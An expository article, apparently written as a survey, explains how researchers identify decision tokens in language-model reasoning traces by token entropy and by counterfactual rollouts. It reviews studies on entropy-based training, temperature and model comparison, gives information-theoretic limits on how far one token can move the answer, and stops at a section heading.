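# Finding the decision tokens in a language model's reasoning: token entropy and counterfactual rollouts

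## What is a decision token?

A decision token is a token whose choice, over the others the model might have produced, substantially changes the distribution of final answers. A large language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, one at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A model working through a mathematics problem in writing may produce thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer. Only a few of these are decision tokens, and most of the others could have been different without changing the final answer.

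Researchers look for decision tokens in two ways. One is to measure how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, on the assumption that at a decision, several tokens should have similar probabilities. The other is to regenerate the rest of the text many times from the same point and count how often each answer appears, which takes more compute. The two methods can identify different tokens because the first measures uncertainty about the next token, while the second measures how the final answers vary.

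### How a model writes out its reasoning

A token is usually a whole word and sometimes part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every token in that vocabulary, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v | x) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

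Here x is the text so far, z(v) is the score of candidate token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting.

A second operation then picks a token using these probabilities, a step that Aboulalaâ (2026) notes most expositions skip, in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token (the greedy token). Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.1 comes up in about one run in ten. The temperature T connects the two methods. Sampling becomes greedy decoding as T approaches 0, T = 1 uses the model's own probabilities, and higher values push all tokens toward equal probability, as the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains.

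A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split one small reasoning model's chains of thought at blank lines and counted hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand.

When a language model samples its tokens, it writes a different text each time for the same question and sometimes reaches a different answer. To study one piece of reasoning, called the base trace, researchers hold it fixed and test its positions one at a time. The prefix at a given position is the question plus everything the model has written up to that position. A rollout is one new continuation that the model generates from a prefix through to a final answer.

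### How unsure, and how much it matters

Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are:

H(x) = −Σ p(v | x) ln p(v | x)

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, when two tokens share it equally. A model that gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would reach 11.5 nats, but real positions rarely come close. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on problems from AIME, a hard American high-school competition. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. They point out that, strictly, the entropy belongs to the position and not to the token chosen there. The same word can be nearly certain at one position and one of many options at another.

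Nothing in the formula refers to the answer. For that one needs a second quantity, the success probability: the share of rollouts from a prefix that reach the correct answer. (A finite number of rollouts only estimates the underlying probability, and the estimate carries noise.) Write S(x) for the success probability at prefix x, and S(x + v) for the success probability once token v has joined the prefix. The two fit together in a simple way:

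S(x) = Σ p(v | x) · S(x + v)

The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each candidate, weighted by how probable each candidate is. The choice matters when S(x + v), the chance of success after candidate v, differs between candidates. Entropy cannot measure this difference because it depends only on the candidates' probabilities.

Success probability requires an answer key and treats all wrong answers alike. If a token moves every rollout from the wrong answer 22 to the wrong answer 24, success probability stays at zero even though the result has changed. The outcome distribution, meaning the share of rollouts from a prefix that end in each possible final answer, captures this change. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) computes one such distribution for each position and one for each candidate token at that position.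 Du and colleagues mostly count how often rollouts match the base trace's answer, whether or not it is correct. That measure suits research into why the model answered as it did, whereas success probability is more useful for improving the model.

The definition also includes the clause "among those the model might have made" because almost any text changes course if someone forces an absurd word into it. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a story that opens with Billy waking up in a hotel, where "spaceship" would have been a plausible alternative to "hotel" but "coconut" would not. They therefore test only alternatives that the model was reasonably likely to sample.

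### Two positions compared

In a made-up trace, the model is about to start a sentence at position A and to write a digit at position B.

| Position | Candidate token | Probability | Rollouts that end correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "So" | 0.5 | 77% |
| A | "Thus" | 0.5 | 77% |
| B | "3" | 0.9 | 85% |
| B | "7" | 0.1 | 5% |

The entropy at A is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At B it is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33 nats. A therefore ranks well above B by entropy, and the cutoff of 0.672 that Wang and colleagues used to identify high-entropy tokens would select A but not B.

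The choice at A affects only style, since the success rate is 77% before A and stays at 77% whichever word the model picks. The success rate before B is also 77% (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 5%), but it falls to 5% if the model draws "7". Out of 100 runs that reach B, about 10 draw "7", and nearly all of those fail. About 23 of the 100 fail in total, so a tenth of the runs account for about two fifths of the failures.

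A base trace that contained the "3" would show only a modest rise at B, from 77% to 85%. The 80-point gap appears only when we compare the "3" with the "7" the model might have written instead. The decoding settings matter too. At a temperature of 0.5, the "7" would come up about once in 80 draws instead of once in 10, and the entropy at B would drop below 0.07 nats. The entropy of the tie at A would stay at 0.69 nats at any temperature, because dividing two equal scores by the same number leaves them equal.

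Position B has a close counterpart in a real trace. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed Llama-3.1-8B on a problem that required the prime factors of 1,092. The correct factorization is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. The model wrote a second 7 in place of the 3, the success probability fell sharply at that digit, and the trace ended with 22 instead of 25. They call a token a cliff token if the estimated success probability drops there by more than a threshold that allows for sampling noise.

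Other papers report cases like position A. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, found that a search by entropy flagged places where a model was choosing between "company" and "company's", which mean nearly the same thing. They addressed this by substituting other tokens and regenerating. *ARES* (2025), a paper on models that reason over images as well as text, similarly reports that punctuation and function words often dominate single-token entropy, while a "but" or "however" that reverses the argument can have very low entropy.

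A larger measurement suggests that small differences are common even where entropy is high. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 500 prefixes from the model Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all at positions in the top 5% by entropy. They ran 128 rollouts for every candidate token with a probability of at least 1%. The best and worst candidates at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by no more than about 14 points in nine cases out of ten. The problems were of medium difficulty, where a token can make the most difference. Part of the gap is also noise, because an estimate near 50% from 128 rollouts has a standard error of about 4 points, and taking the highest and lowest of several such estimates widens the gap. Yang and colleagues checked by simulation that noise could not explain all of the variation, so the candidates do differ,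 but mostly not as much as "3" and "7" do at B.

A high-entropy token can still affect the answer. Bigelow and colleagues describe a model that is asked about the British head of state and writes "The current year is" before answering. It answers Queen Elizabeth if it continues with 2021 and King Charles if it continues with 2024. If the two years were equally likely, the choice between them would have high entropy and would also determine the answer. But an even split between "So" and "Thus" would have the same entropy, so you can't tell from entropy alone whether a choice affects the answer.

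The two ideas are easy to confuse because the term "forking token" has been used for both. Bigelow and colleagues used it for tokens that lead to a very different outcome if exchanged. Half a year later, Wang and colleagues used it for high-entropy tokens. A is a forking token only under Wang's definition, and B only under Bigelow's. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines even "decision points" by entropy alone, as positions where it exceeds a threshold. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews work on shortening chains of thought and finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks or only uncertainty in the model.

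### Why anyone wants to find them

The most obvious use of decision tokens is to explain an answer. Reading a chain of thought does not always reveal which parts of it mattered. Du and colleagues describe a geometry solution in which the model twice wrote, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. The first passage left its chance of reaching its eventual answer unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign in the coordinates of a point, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Token probabilities at the end of the text don't reveal which parts mattered either. Bigelow and colleagues observe that the last few tokens are close to certain given everything before them, so any uncertainty occurred earlier in the text.

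Another use is to find where an error began. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran 64 rollouts from each token of wrong solutions. They looked for the critical token, the first from which no rollout reached the correct answer and after which the success rate stayed below 5%. In their lead example it is "owed", where "paid" would have given the model a much better chance. In 65 of 100 wrong solutions to grade-school problems, and 87 of 100 to harder competition problems, the critical token differed from the error that human annotators had marked. When they forced the model to write a different token there, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, compared with none of the rollouts that kept the critical token. Most attempts still failed, so the chance of success may well have dropped earlier. Ko and colleagues designed the cliff token to catch such earlier drops.

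Developers also want to find decision tokens so that they can target them in training. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft trained its phi-4 model partly on pairs of single tokens, one that raised the chance of success and one that lowered it. The report illustrates the reason with a GPT-4o solution that began with a 31% chance of success. The token "negative", which had probability 0.31, sharply raised that chance, and a later token with probability 0.12 sharply lowered it again. Training on the whole solution as a good example would have reinforced both tokens, and much of the training would have gone to other improbable tokens that made no difference. The harmful choices were not always mistakes. In another example, two ways of clearing the fractions from an equation were equally valid, but the model reached the right answer more reliably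 with one of them, so whether a token is a decision token depends on the model that continues from it.

The same knowledge could be used to steer a model while it writes. Yang and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the model's internal activity to estimate which candidate token was more likely to lead to a correct answer, and used it to select tokens at up to 64 high-entropy positions per trace. On 100 new problems, the share of correct continuations rose from 50.2% to 54.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.6 to 8.3 points, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

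## Why did researchers take high entropy as the sign of a decision?

A decision needs alternatives, and entropy measures whether the model had any. If one token holds 99.9% of the probability, about 999 out of 1,000 runs will contain it, so the other tokens rarely affect the outcome. Where entropy is high, different runs write different tokens, so it is natural to suppose that runs with different final answers diverge at these positions.

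Entropy also takes almost no extra computation, because it uses only the probabilities that the model already computes to write its next token, in a calculation called a forward pass. Rollouts take far more, since sampling 64 from each position of a 5,000-token trace would mean generating 320,000 continuations. Entropy can be calculated without an answer key, so it works on questions that no program can mark, and it is available while the model is still writing.

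In June 2025, Wang and colleagues preferred entropy even for problems with known answers. Lin and colleagues had identified critical tokens by whether rollouts reached the correct answer, but Wang and colleagues suggested that entropy might more accurately reflect how the models work.

### The words at uncertain positions

Wang and colleagues ranked tokens by average entropy, using every token that appeared more than 100 times in their million-token sample. Connectives such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because" ranked near the top, along with words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "define". Word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions ranked at the bottom. People often write "however" or "suppose" when about to change direction, so the ranking fits the idea that high entropy marks a fork in the reasoning.

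The ranking uses each word's average entropy, so it doesn't show which words make up the most uncertain fifth of tokens. A very common word with a middling average could account for more of that fifth than "unless" does. Most of the top words are scaffold tokens (connectives and formatting rather than substantive content), so a choice among them may affect only style, as at position A in the worked example.

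In the same month, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Reasoning with Exploration*. Words they classed as pivotal tokens, such as "first", "because" and "however", had significantly higher average entropy than the remaining tokens. They also counted any sentence with a keyword such as "verify" or "check" as reflection, in which the model comments on its own work, and these sentences had higher average entropy too. So did the sentences least like anything the model had written before reinforcement learning.

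The model does seem less certain of its next word when it links two steps, checks its work or tries something unusual. But Cheng and colleagues defined these groups after seeing which words had high entropy, and they identified reflection by its wording alone. A sentence containing "check" counted as reflection whether or not the check found anything. In the geometry solution that Du and colleagues described, two nearly identical passages of self-doubt had very different effects on the answer, and a keyword search would not distinguish between them.

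### Changing the temperature

Wang and colleagues also had the model solve AIME problems with two temperatures, one for positions with an entropy above 0.672 nats and one for all other positions. They varied one temperature while holding the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the high-entropy positions improved accuracy, but raising it elsewhere could turn the text into nonsense.

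This is better evidence than a list of words, because it shows that variety at the uncertain positions helps the model reach correct answers. But much of the contrast follows from arithmetic. At a position with two candidate tokens and an entropy of 0.01 nats, the less likely token has a probability of about 0.13%, or one in 770. A temperature of 0.5 reduces this to about one in 590,000, which makes almost no difference because the model hardly ever wrote that token anyway. A temperature of 2 raises it to one in 29, and a long trace contains thousands of such positions, so unlikely tokens quickly accumulate. This would happen even if no single one of those positions had much to do with the answer.

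The test also changed the temperature at about a fifth of all positions at once, so a few decisive positions among hundreds of harmless ones could produce the same result.

### Training on the uncertain fifth

Wang and colleagues' main experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in correct solutions and lowers the probability of those in incorrect ones. Normally every token in a solution has equal weight in this update, but Wang and colleagues used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch.

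They did this with Qwen3 base models of three sizes. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to reason. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Base model | Test | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
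| Qwen3-8B | Average of six tests | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Average of six tests | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 55.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 45.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Average of six tests | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Discarding four fifths of the updates did not harm the smallest model and helped the larger ones. When Wang and colleagues trained the 8B model only on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, its performance fell substantially. The 32B model's advantage also carried over to programming problems, although all the training problems were mathematical. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, improved too, but its scores were so low that Wang and colleagues considered this result less convincing.

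This is a strong case for using entropy to choose which tokens to train on. It shows that the uncertain tokens are enough to learn from, but not that each of them affects the answer. When a token with probability p is sampled, the update changes its score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which is close to zero at p = 0.999. About half of all tokens are near that level of certainty, so whatever their effect on the answer, dropping them from training loses little and training on them alone teaches the model little.

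Training on tokens that don't affect the answer also does little harm. If "So" and "Thus" lead to correct answers equally often, then each appears in correct and incorrect solutions in the same proportions, and the credit and blame it receives cancel out on average. Training on a large set of tokens can therefore succeed even if only a few of them affect the answer.

The update can also succeed while skipping some tokens that matter. With an entropy cutoff near 0.672, for example, it would skip the harmful "7" at position B.

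The size of the gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues reported no run on a randomly chosen fifth of the tokens, which would have separated the benefit of choosing uncertain tokens from the benefit of training on fewer tokens. Second, the models trained on the highest-entropy fifth wrote longer solutions. The 32B model's average rose from about 5,800 tokens to 7,200, and some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

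Cheng and colleagues kept the updates for all tokens but gave uncertain ones more weight. If A is the credit that a token would normally receive (negative for blame) and H is its entropy, they replaced A with

A + min(αH, |A| / 2)

where α was 0.4 or 0.1, depending on the training algorithm. The cap keeps the bonus from turning blame into credit. With one standard algorithm, GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 10.7% without the bonus to 11.8% with it. With another, PPO, it rose from 7.9% to 11.7%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the gains were about three points with either algorithm.

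The results for pivotal words fit the heuristic less well. After training with the bonus, the model used pivotal words and reflective sentences more often, but with much lower entropy. This is expected, because giving a token extra credit makes it more probable. But "because" can still link the steps of an argument when the model has little uncertainty left about writing it. A fixed entropy cutoff might therefore flag the word before training and miss it afterwards.

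### Where two models disagree

Another way to look for decisions is to compare a model with a better one. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* did this with four pairs of models, each a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning. The base model wrote solutions to MATH-500 problems by greedy decoding, and the researchers recorded which token the trained model ranked first at each position. The two models ranked different tokens first at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the base model's entropy there was 7.6 to 12.6 times as high as where they agreed. At the positions where they disagreed, the trained model's top token was usually the base model's second.

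So reinforcement learning had mostly reordered the leading candidates at uncertain positions, but the order is also easiest to change there. If two tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a shift of 0.04 in the difference between their scores is enough to swap them, while at 99% and 1% it takes a shift of 4.6. Even a small random disturbance of the scores, with no effect on the quality of the reasoning, would therefore change the first choice mainly where entropy is high, including at even splits between interchangeable words such as "So" and "Thus".

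The researchers then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's top choice wherever the two differed. With these replacements, the base model matched the trained model's score exactly, while random replacements did not improve its score. The exact match was bound to happen under greedy decoding, because replacing every token that differs from the trained model's top choice produces the same text that the trained model would have written.

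In a second, more informative version of the experiment, the researchers ignored where the models disagreed and inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, which affected between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. This matched the trained model's score in one pair of models, came close in another, and substantially improved on the base model in the remaining two. Replacing tokens only at uncertain positions thus recovered much of the benefit of training, which the design did not guarantee. The experiment doesn't show how many of the replacements were necessary.

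They also built a training method on this idea. It uses 20 solutions to each of 50 problems and adjusts the model's choices only at high-entropy positions. For Qwen2.5-7B, it cost about $5 and raised the MATH-500 score from 58.6% to 70.6%. Two published versions of the same model, trained with full reinforcement learning at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300, scored 65.6% and 73.2%. The method gives every selected token in a correct solution the same credit, so the caution about Wang and colleagues' training result applies to this one too.

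A larger gap between models gives a more striking result. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, had the small Qwen3-0.6B base model write solutions and compared its probabilities at each position with those of Qwen3-8B, a much stronger reasoning model. They measured disagreement by cross-entropy:

D(x) = −Σ p_small(v | x) ln p_large(v | x)

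The cross-entropy between the small model and the large one is high when the small model assigns high probability to tokens that the large model finds unlikely. About 8% of tokens accounted for most of the disagreement. The sharpest disagreements were most common about 5% of the way through a response, and they largely overlapped with the positions where the small model was most uncertain. Some of that overlap comes from the formula, because cross-entropy equals the small model's own entropy plus a term for the difference between the two models.

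In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen and colleagues counted a token as planning if it was on a list of words such as "so", "then" and "wait", and as execution if it was a number, a mathematical symbol or the like. They left out all other tokens. Planning words made up 1.9% of the classified tokens overall and 15.8% of those in the top 1% by entropy, about eight times the share. The other five-sixths or so of that top group were execution tokens. These figures support a weaker claim than the conference's plain-language summary of the paper, which describes the high-entropy positions as mostly planning moments.

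Their intervention is harder to dismiss. At positions of high disagreement, the large model supplied one token and the small model then continued. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests for this and other ways of choosing the positions.

| How the positions were chosen | Share of tokens replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0% | 13.0% |
| At random | 10% | 17.7% |
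| At random | 25% | 26.4% |
| Start of the response | 25% | 25.7% |
| High disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% |
| High disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% |
| High entropy in the small model | about 8% | 65.8% |

The large model scored 78.1% by itself. With its help at only the 8% of positions chosen by entropy, the small model closed most of the gap, and it did far better than with help at a similar share of random positions. This may be the best evidence for the heuristic, since the positions were chosen by the small model's uncertainty and the results were judged by whether the final answers were correct.

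Still, 8% of a 5,000-token solution is 400 tokens, and Shen and colleagues did not test them one by one. Some of the benefit may also come from a change in the overall style of reasoning. In one example, a word problem about goals in a soccer match, the small model on its own produced several short, wrong solutions and then repeated itself indefinitely. When the large model supplied tokens at points of disagreement, the small model reread an ambiguous sentence, checked its work and reached the correct answer, 16. The supplied tokens included "Hmm", "But" and "Let". Many such words together could make a hasty solution more careful even if no single word decided the answer.

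Shen and colleagues also found that entropy helps predict failure. They averaged the entropy of the 100 most uncertain tokens in each solution. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen wrong solution had a higher average than a randomly chosen correct one about 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. However, this average doesn't locate the token where a solution went wrong.

### Redrawing the text after a jump in entropy

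In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) regenerated the text from one position at a time, which none of these experiments did. They were working on a method that improves a solution by repeatedly cutting it at some position and rewriting the rest. The method keeps or rejects each new version by a rule that favors solutions with a high overall probability under the model. An earlier version chose its cuts at random, so it often rewrote details but seldom the approach.

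Zhou and colleagues instead cut where entropy has just risen. If h(t) is the entropy at position t, the jump is

Δ(t) = max(0, h(t) − h(t − 1))

The researchers used the jump in entropy because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, while the model works out the consequences. To check whether jumps mark decisions, they generated one solution to each MATH-500 problem and chose ten positions in it, five from the tenth with the largest jumps and five from the tenth with the smallest. They then regenerated the rest of the solution 16 times from each position. After the largest jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% after the smallest, a ratio of about 1.36 before rounding. The wording also varied more after the largest jumps, by a factor of 1.33.

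Sixteen redraws gave about ten different answers in one group and seven or eight in the other. The comparison group contained only positions where entropy had not risen at all, so the difference from a typical position is probably smaller. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they matched the groups for how far into the solution the cuts fell, which matters because an early cut leaves more text to vary.

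The improved method gives some indirect support. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.9% on MATH-500 with it, against 67.4% with random cuts. But Zhou and colleagues tested six combinations of model and benchmark for statistical significance, and only two showed a clear advantage over random cuts. The other four results, three gains and a loss, could be due to chance. They also proved that, in a simplified model of reasoning, the number of rewrites their method needs grows with the number of decisions in a solution, not with its length. The proof assumes that entropy jumps at every decision and nowhere else, so it can't be evidence that real models behave this way.

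Even a perfectly matched version of the redrawing experiment would have trouble identifying decision tokens. Redrawing everything after a cut measures how much is still undecided at that point, including all later choices. In the worked example, text redrawn from just before position A reaches the correct answer as often as text redrawn from just before position B, although only the choice at B matters. The difference between A and B appears only when the rollouts start after each candidate token.

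## What can token entropy tell us about the final answer?

A token's entropy limits how much the token can affect the final answer, but nearly all tokens affect it far less than this limit allows. Both facts follow from the rules of probability, without any experiment.

### How much uncertainty the answer has

The outcome distribution at a prefix has an entropy of its own. Call it the answer entropy, U(x). It uses the same formula as token entropy, but sums over final answers instead of next tokens, and it is 0 when every rollout from x ends in the same answer. When the model adds a token, the answer entropy can rise or fall. The average fall is the information that the token adds about the answer:

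I(x) = U(x) − Σ p(v | x) · U(x + v)

Information in this sense is symmetric. On average, learning the token removes as much uncertainty about the answer as learning the answer would remove about the token. Learning the answer can't remove more uncertainty about the token than there was to begin with, so

0 ≤ I(x) ≤ H(x)

Before the first token of a run, the answer entropy is U(q), where q is the question. By the end, the answer is in the text, so the answer entropy is 0. The tokens in between must account for the whole drop, so by the chain rule of information theory, I(x) summed over a run and averaged over runs equals U(q).

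Suppose a model's solutions are 1,000 tokens long with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token, and 80% of them reach one answer and 20% another. The total entropy of the text is 300 nats, while the entropy of the answer is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.5 nats. So less than 0.2% of the text's entropy can reflect uncertainty about the answer, and the other 299.5 nats come from variation among solutions that reach the same answer.

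An average of 0.3 nats is realistic. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) reports averages between 0.09 and 0.56 nats for small models writing their own solutions. The answer's entropy is small compared with 300 nats even when the model is very unsure of the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed completely at random would have an answer entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is 2.3% of 300.

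In the worked example, the choice at position A adds no information about whether the answer is correct, although its token entropy is 0.69 nats. The choice at position B adds 0.14 nats, out of a token entropy of 0.33. If the choices in a run provide 0.5 nats of information about correctness in total, the run can contain only three or four positions like B on average. It could instead contain 200 small decisions that each move the success probability up or down by about three points, because such small shifts provide very little information. The chain rule allows either pattern. Yang and colleagues measured gaps of around seven points between the best and worst candidates, which suggests that small decisions are common, at least at uncertain positions.

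The information a token carries about the final answer also measures the token's influence on that answer. The model samples each token at random given the prefix, and everything it writes afterwards depends only on the text so far, so no hidden third factor can link the token to the answer. This holds for on-policy text, which the model samples itself, but not once someone inserts a token from outside.

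### How far one token can move the success probability

I(x) is an average over the candidates at a position, but researchers who study a base trace want to know about the one token that it contains. A similar limit applies to that token. Let p be its probability and R the average success probability after all the other candidates. The weighted average that gives S(x) then has just two terms:

S(x) = p · S(x + v) + (1 − p) · R

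Rearranging gives the shift that the token causes:

S(x + v) − S(x) = (1 − p) · (S(x + v) − R)

Two success probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a token with probability p can't shift the success probability by more than 1 − p in either direction. The "3" at position B, with a probability of 0.9, could have shifted it by at most 10 points and raised it by 8. The "7", with a probability of 0.1, could have shifted it by up to 90 points and lowered it by 72. The same limit applies to cliff tokens. If a cliff token had a probability of 0.9, the fall there can't exceed 10 points, and any larger measured fall must be noise.

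*ACPO* (Xie, You and colleagues, 2026) gives an inequality that connects this limit to entropy. The entropy H at a position is at least −ln p, where p is the probability of the most probable token. So p is at least e^(−H), and that token can shift the success probability by at most 1 − e^(−H). About half of all tokens have entropy below 0.01 nats, where the maximum shift is one percentage point. The maximum is 9.5 points at 0.1 nats and 49 points at the cutoff of 0.672 nats.

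Most tokens in a trace are the most probable token at their position. Xie and colleagues found this for 89.4% of about 24,000 tokens generated by Qwen3-8B-Base. For the rest, low entropy is a poor guide to the size of the effect. An improbable token can shift the success probability by almost 100 points at any position, although such tokens rarely appear where entropy is low.

Rare events add up over a long text, though. If a calculation has 500 steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error at each, the entropy at every step is about 0.008 nats, far too low for any entropy filter to select, yet 39% of the runs fail. A single position needs high entropy to change the answer in many runs, but a large set of low-entropy positions can do so together.

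### Why a confident mistake is not a decision

A slip is an improbable error, but models also make errors that are almost certain, such as writing down a formula they have learned wrongly. Suppose the wrong symbol has a probability of 0.999 and leads to success 2% of the time, while the right symbol has a probability of 0.001 and leads to success 95% of the time. The success probability is then 2.1% before the symbol and 2.0% after the wrong one.

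The wrong symbol is not a decision token in the model's own sampling by the definition used here, because something earlier in the text or in the model's training had already made the symbol and the resulting failure nearly inevitable. Rollouts from just before and just after the symbol would show no measurable difference.

Yet forcing the right symbol into the text would raise the success probability from 2% to 95%. A teacher marking the solution would circle this error, and knowing where it is helps in correcting the model. But the error doesn't explain why some of the model's runs succeed and others fail, since only one run in a thousand contains the right symbol. Entropy doesn't help find such an error, because the model is as confident here as when it copies a number correctly.

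### Where the rest of the entropy goes

If only half a nat in 300 concerns the answer, the rest must come from something else. Papamichalis and Ruane divide the vocabulary into scaffold tokens and content, which is everything else. Their main list of scaffold tokens has 71 connectives, such as "wait", "so" and "however", plus punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. They deliberately count mathematical operators such as "+" as content.

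At each position the model then faces up to three questions: whether to write a scaffold token at all (the gate), which scaffold token to write, and which content token to write if not. Let g be the total probability of all scaffold tokens. The token entropy splits exactly into three parts:

H(x) = h(g) + g · H_scaffold + (1 − g) · H_content

Here h(g) = −g ln g − (1 − g) ln(1 − g) is the entropy of the gate. H_scaffold is the entropy of the choice among scaffold tokens, given that the model writes one, and H_content is the corresponding entropy for content tokens.

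Papamichalis and Ruane use this formula to construct two positions that token entropy ranks in the wrong order. The first is at the boundary between two thoughts. The model's probability is spread over whether to write a connective and which one, but the content that comes next is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 nats. The second is in the middle of a calculation, where a connective is unlikely and the content entropy is 1.34 nats. Token entropy is still higher at the boundary.

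One position can have higher total entropy than another even if its content entropy is much lower. If the model is equally likely to write a connective or content, with four equally likely connectives and a content entropy of 0.08 nats, the total entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 0.08, or 1.43 nats. At a position where the model is sure to write content, and the content entropy is 1.34 nats, the total is also 1.34 nats.

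To see how much this matters in practice, they measured the three parts in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows what share of the most uncertain 20% of positions they classed as scaffold-driven.

| Model and text | Average entropy (nats) | Gate | Choice of scaffold | Choice of content | Scaffold-driven share of top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, reading worked solutions | 2.89 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 86.0% | 0% |
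| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading worked solutions | 0.49 | 18.8% | 7.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reading worked solutions | 0.71 | 18.1% | 14.7% | 67.2% | 27.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reading worked solutions | 0.79 | 19.4% | 20.9% | 59.7% | 41.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, writing its own | 0.45 | 19.4% | 19.3% | 61.2% | 38.7% |

The R1-Distill model learned to imitate the long solutions of a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Across the models trained on mathematical text or distilled in this way, the scaffold-driven share of the top fifth ranged from 26% to 41%. The models differ in other ways, so we can't conclude from the table that the training caused the increase. But the problem is largest in the kind of model researchers most often apply entropy to. When R1-Distill wrote its own solutions to MATH-500 problems, only 59% of the most uncertain fifth of positions stayed in the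 top fifth when ranked by content entropy.

Even in the distilled model, content accounts for about 60% of the entropy, so most of it remains after the scaffolding is removed. In a text with 300 nats, that would be about 180 nats, when the uncertainty about the answer is only half a nat. Nearly all the uncertainty about content must therefore have no effect on the answer either, as when a model chooses between "company" and "company's" or decides which of two terms to add first. Ranking by content entropy removes one large source of false positives, but it doesn't separate choices between synonyms from choices between a right and a wrong digit.

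### Can a connective steer the reasoning?

One objection to treating connectives as filler is that reasoning changes direction at them. For example, a model may check its work after writing "but" when it would have gone straight to the answer after writing "so". If this is right, ignoring connectives discards the decisions that researchers are looking for.

Papamichalis and Ruane accept the objection in principle and work out how such a choice could matter. Imagine replacing every scaffold token in a finished solution with the same blank. If the answer is still readable, the answer entropy obeys

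U(q) ≤ G + C + Λ

where G and C are the gate and content parts of the entropy, added up over the text and averaged over runs. The term Λ, the leakage, is the information that passes from the choice of scaffold tokens into the rest of the text. When a connective has no effect on anything the model writes later, the choice among connectives adds nothing to Λ and can't affect the answer, however uncertain it was.

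In an extreme case, a model chooses between two connectives with equal probability, and each one determines a different answer. The gate and content parts are then zero, and all ln 2 of the answer entropy comes from the connective. In ordinary solutions, the gate and content parts already add up to hundreds of times the answer entropy, so the inequality is too loose to rule anything out, though it does show that leakage is what to look for.

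They then tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for leakage by having it continue from the same position after different connectives and comparing the first content tokens that followed. The connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.85), so connectives clearly influence what comes next.

This is much weaker than showing that connectives influence the answer. Grammar alone makes some words more likely after "because" than after "wait", and two sentences that open differently can make the same point. The information about the next content word also exceeds 0.5 nats, the total entropy of an answer split 80/20, so most of it must fade before the end of a typical solution. The measurement refutes the claim that connectives are inert, but finding the ones that change the answer still requires rollouts that run to a final answer.

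### Few uncertain tokens belong to plans

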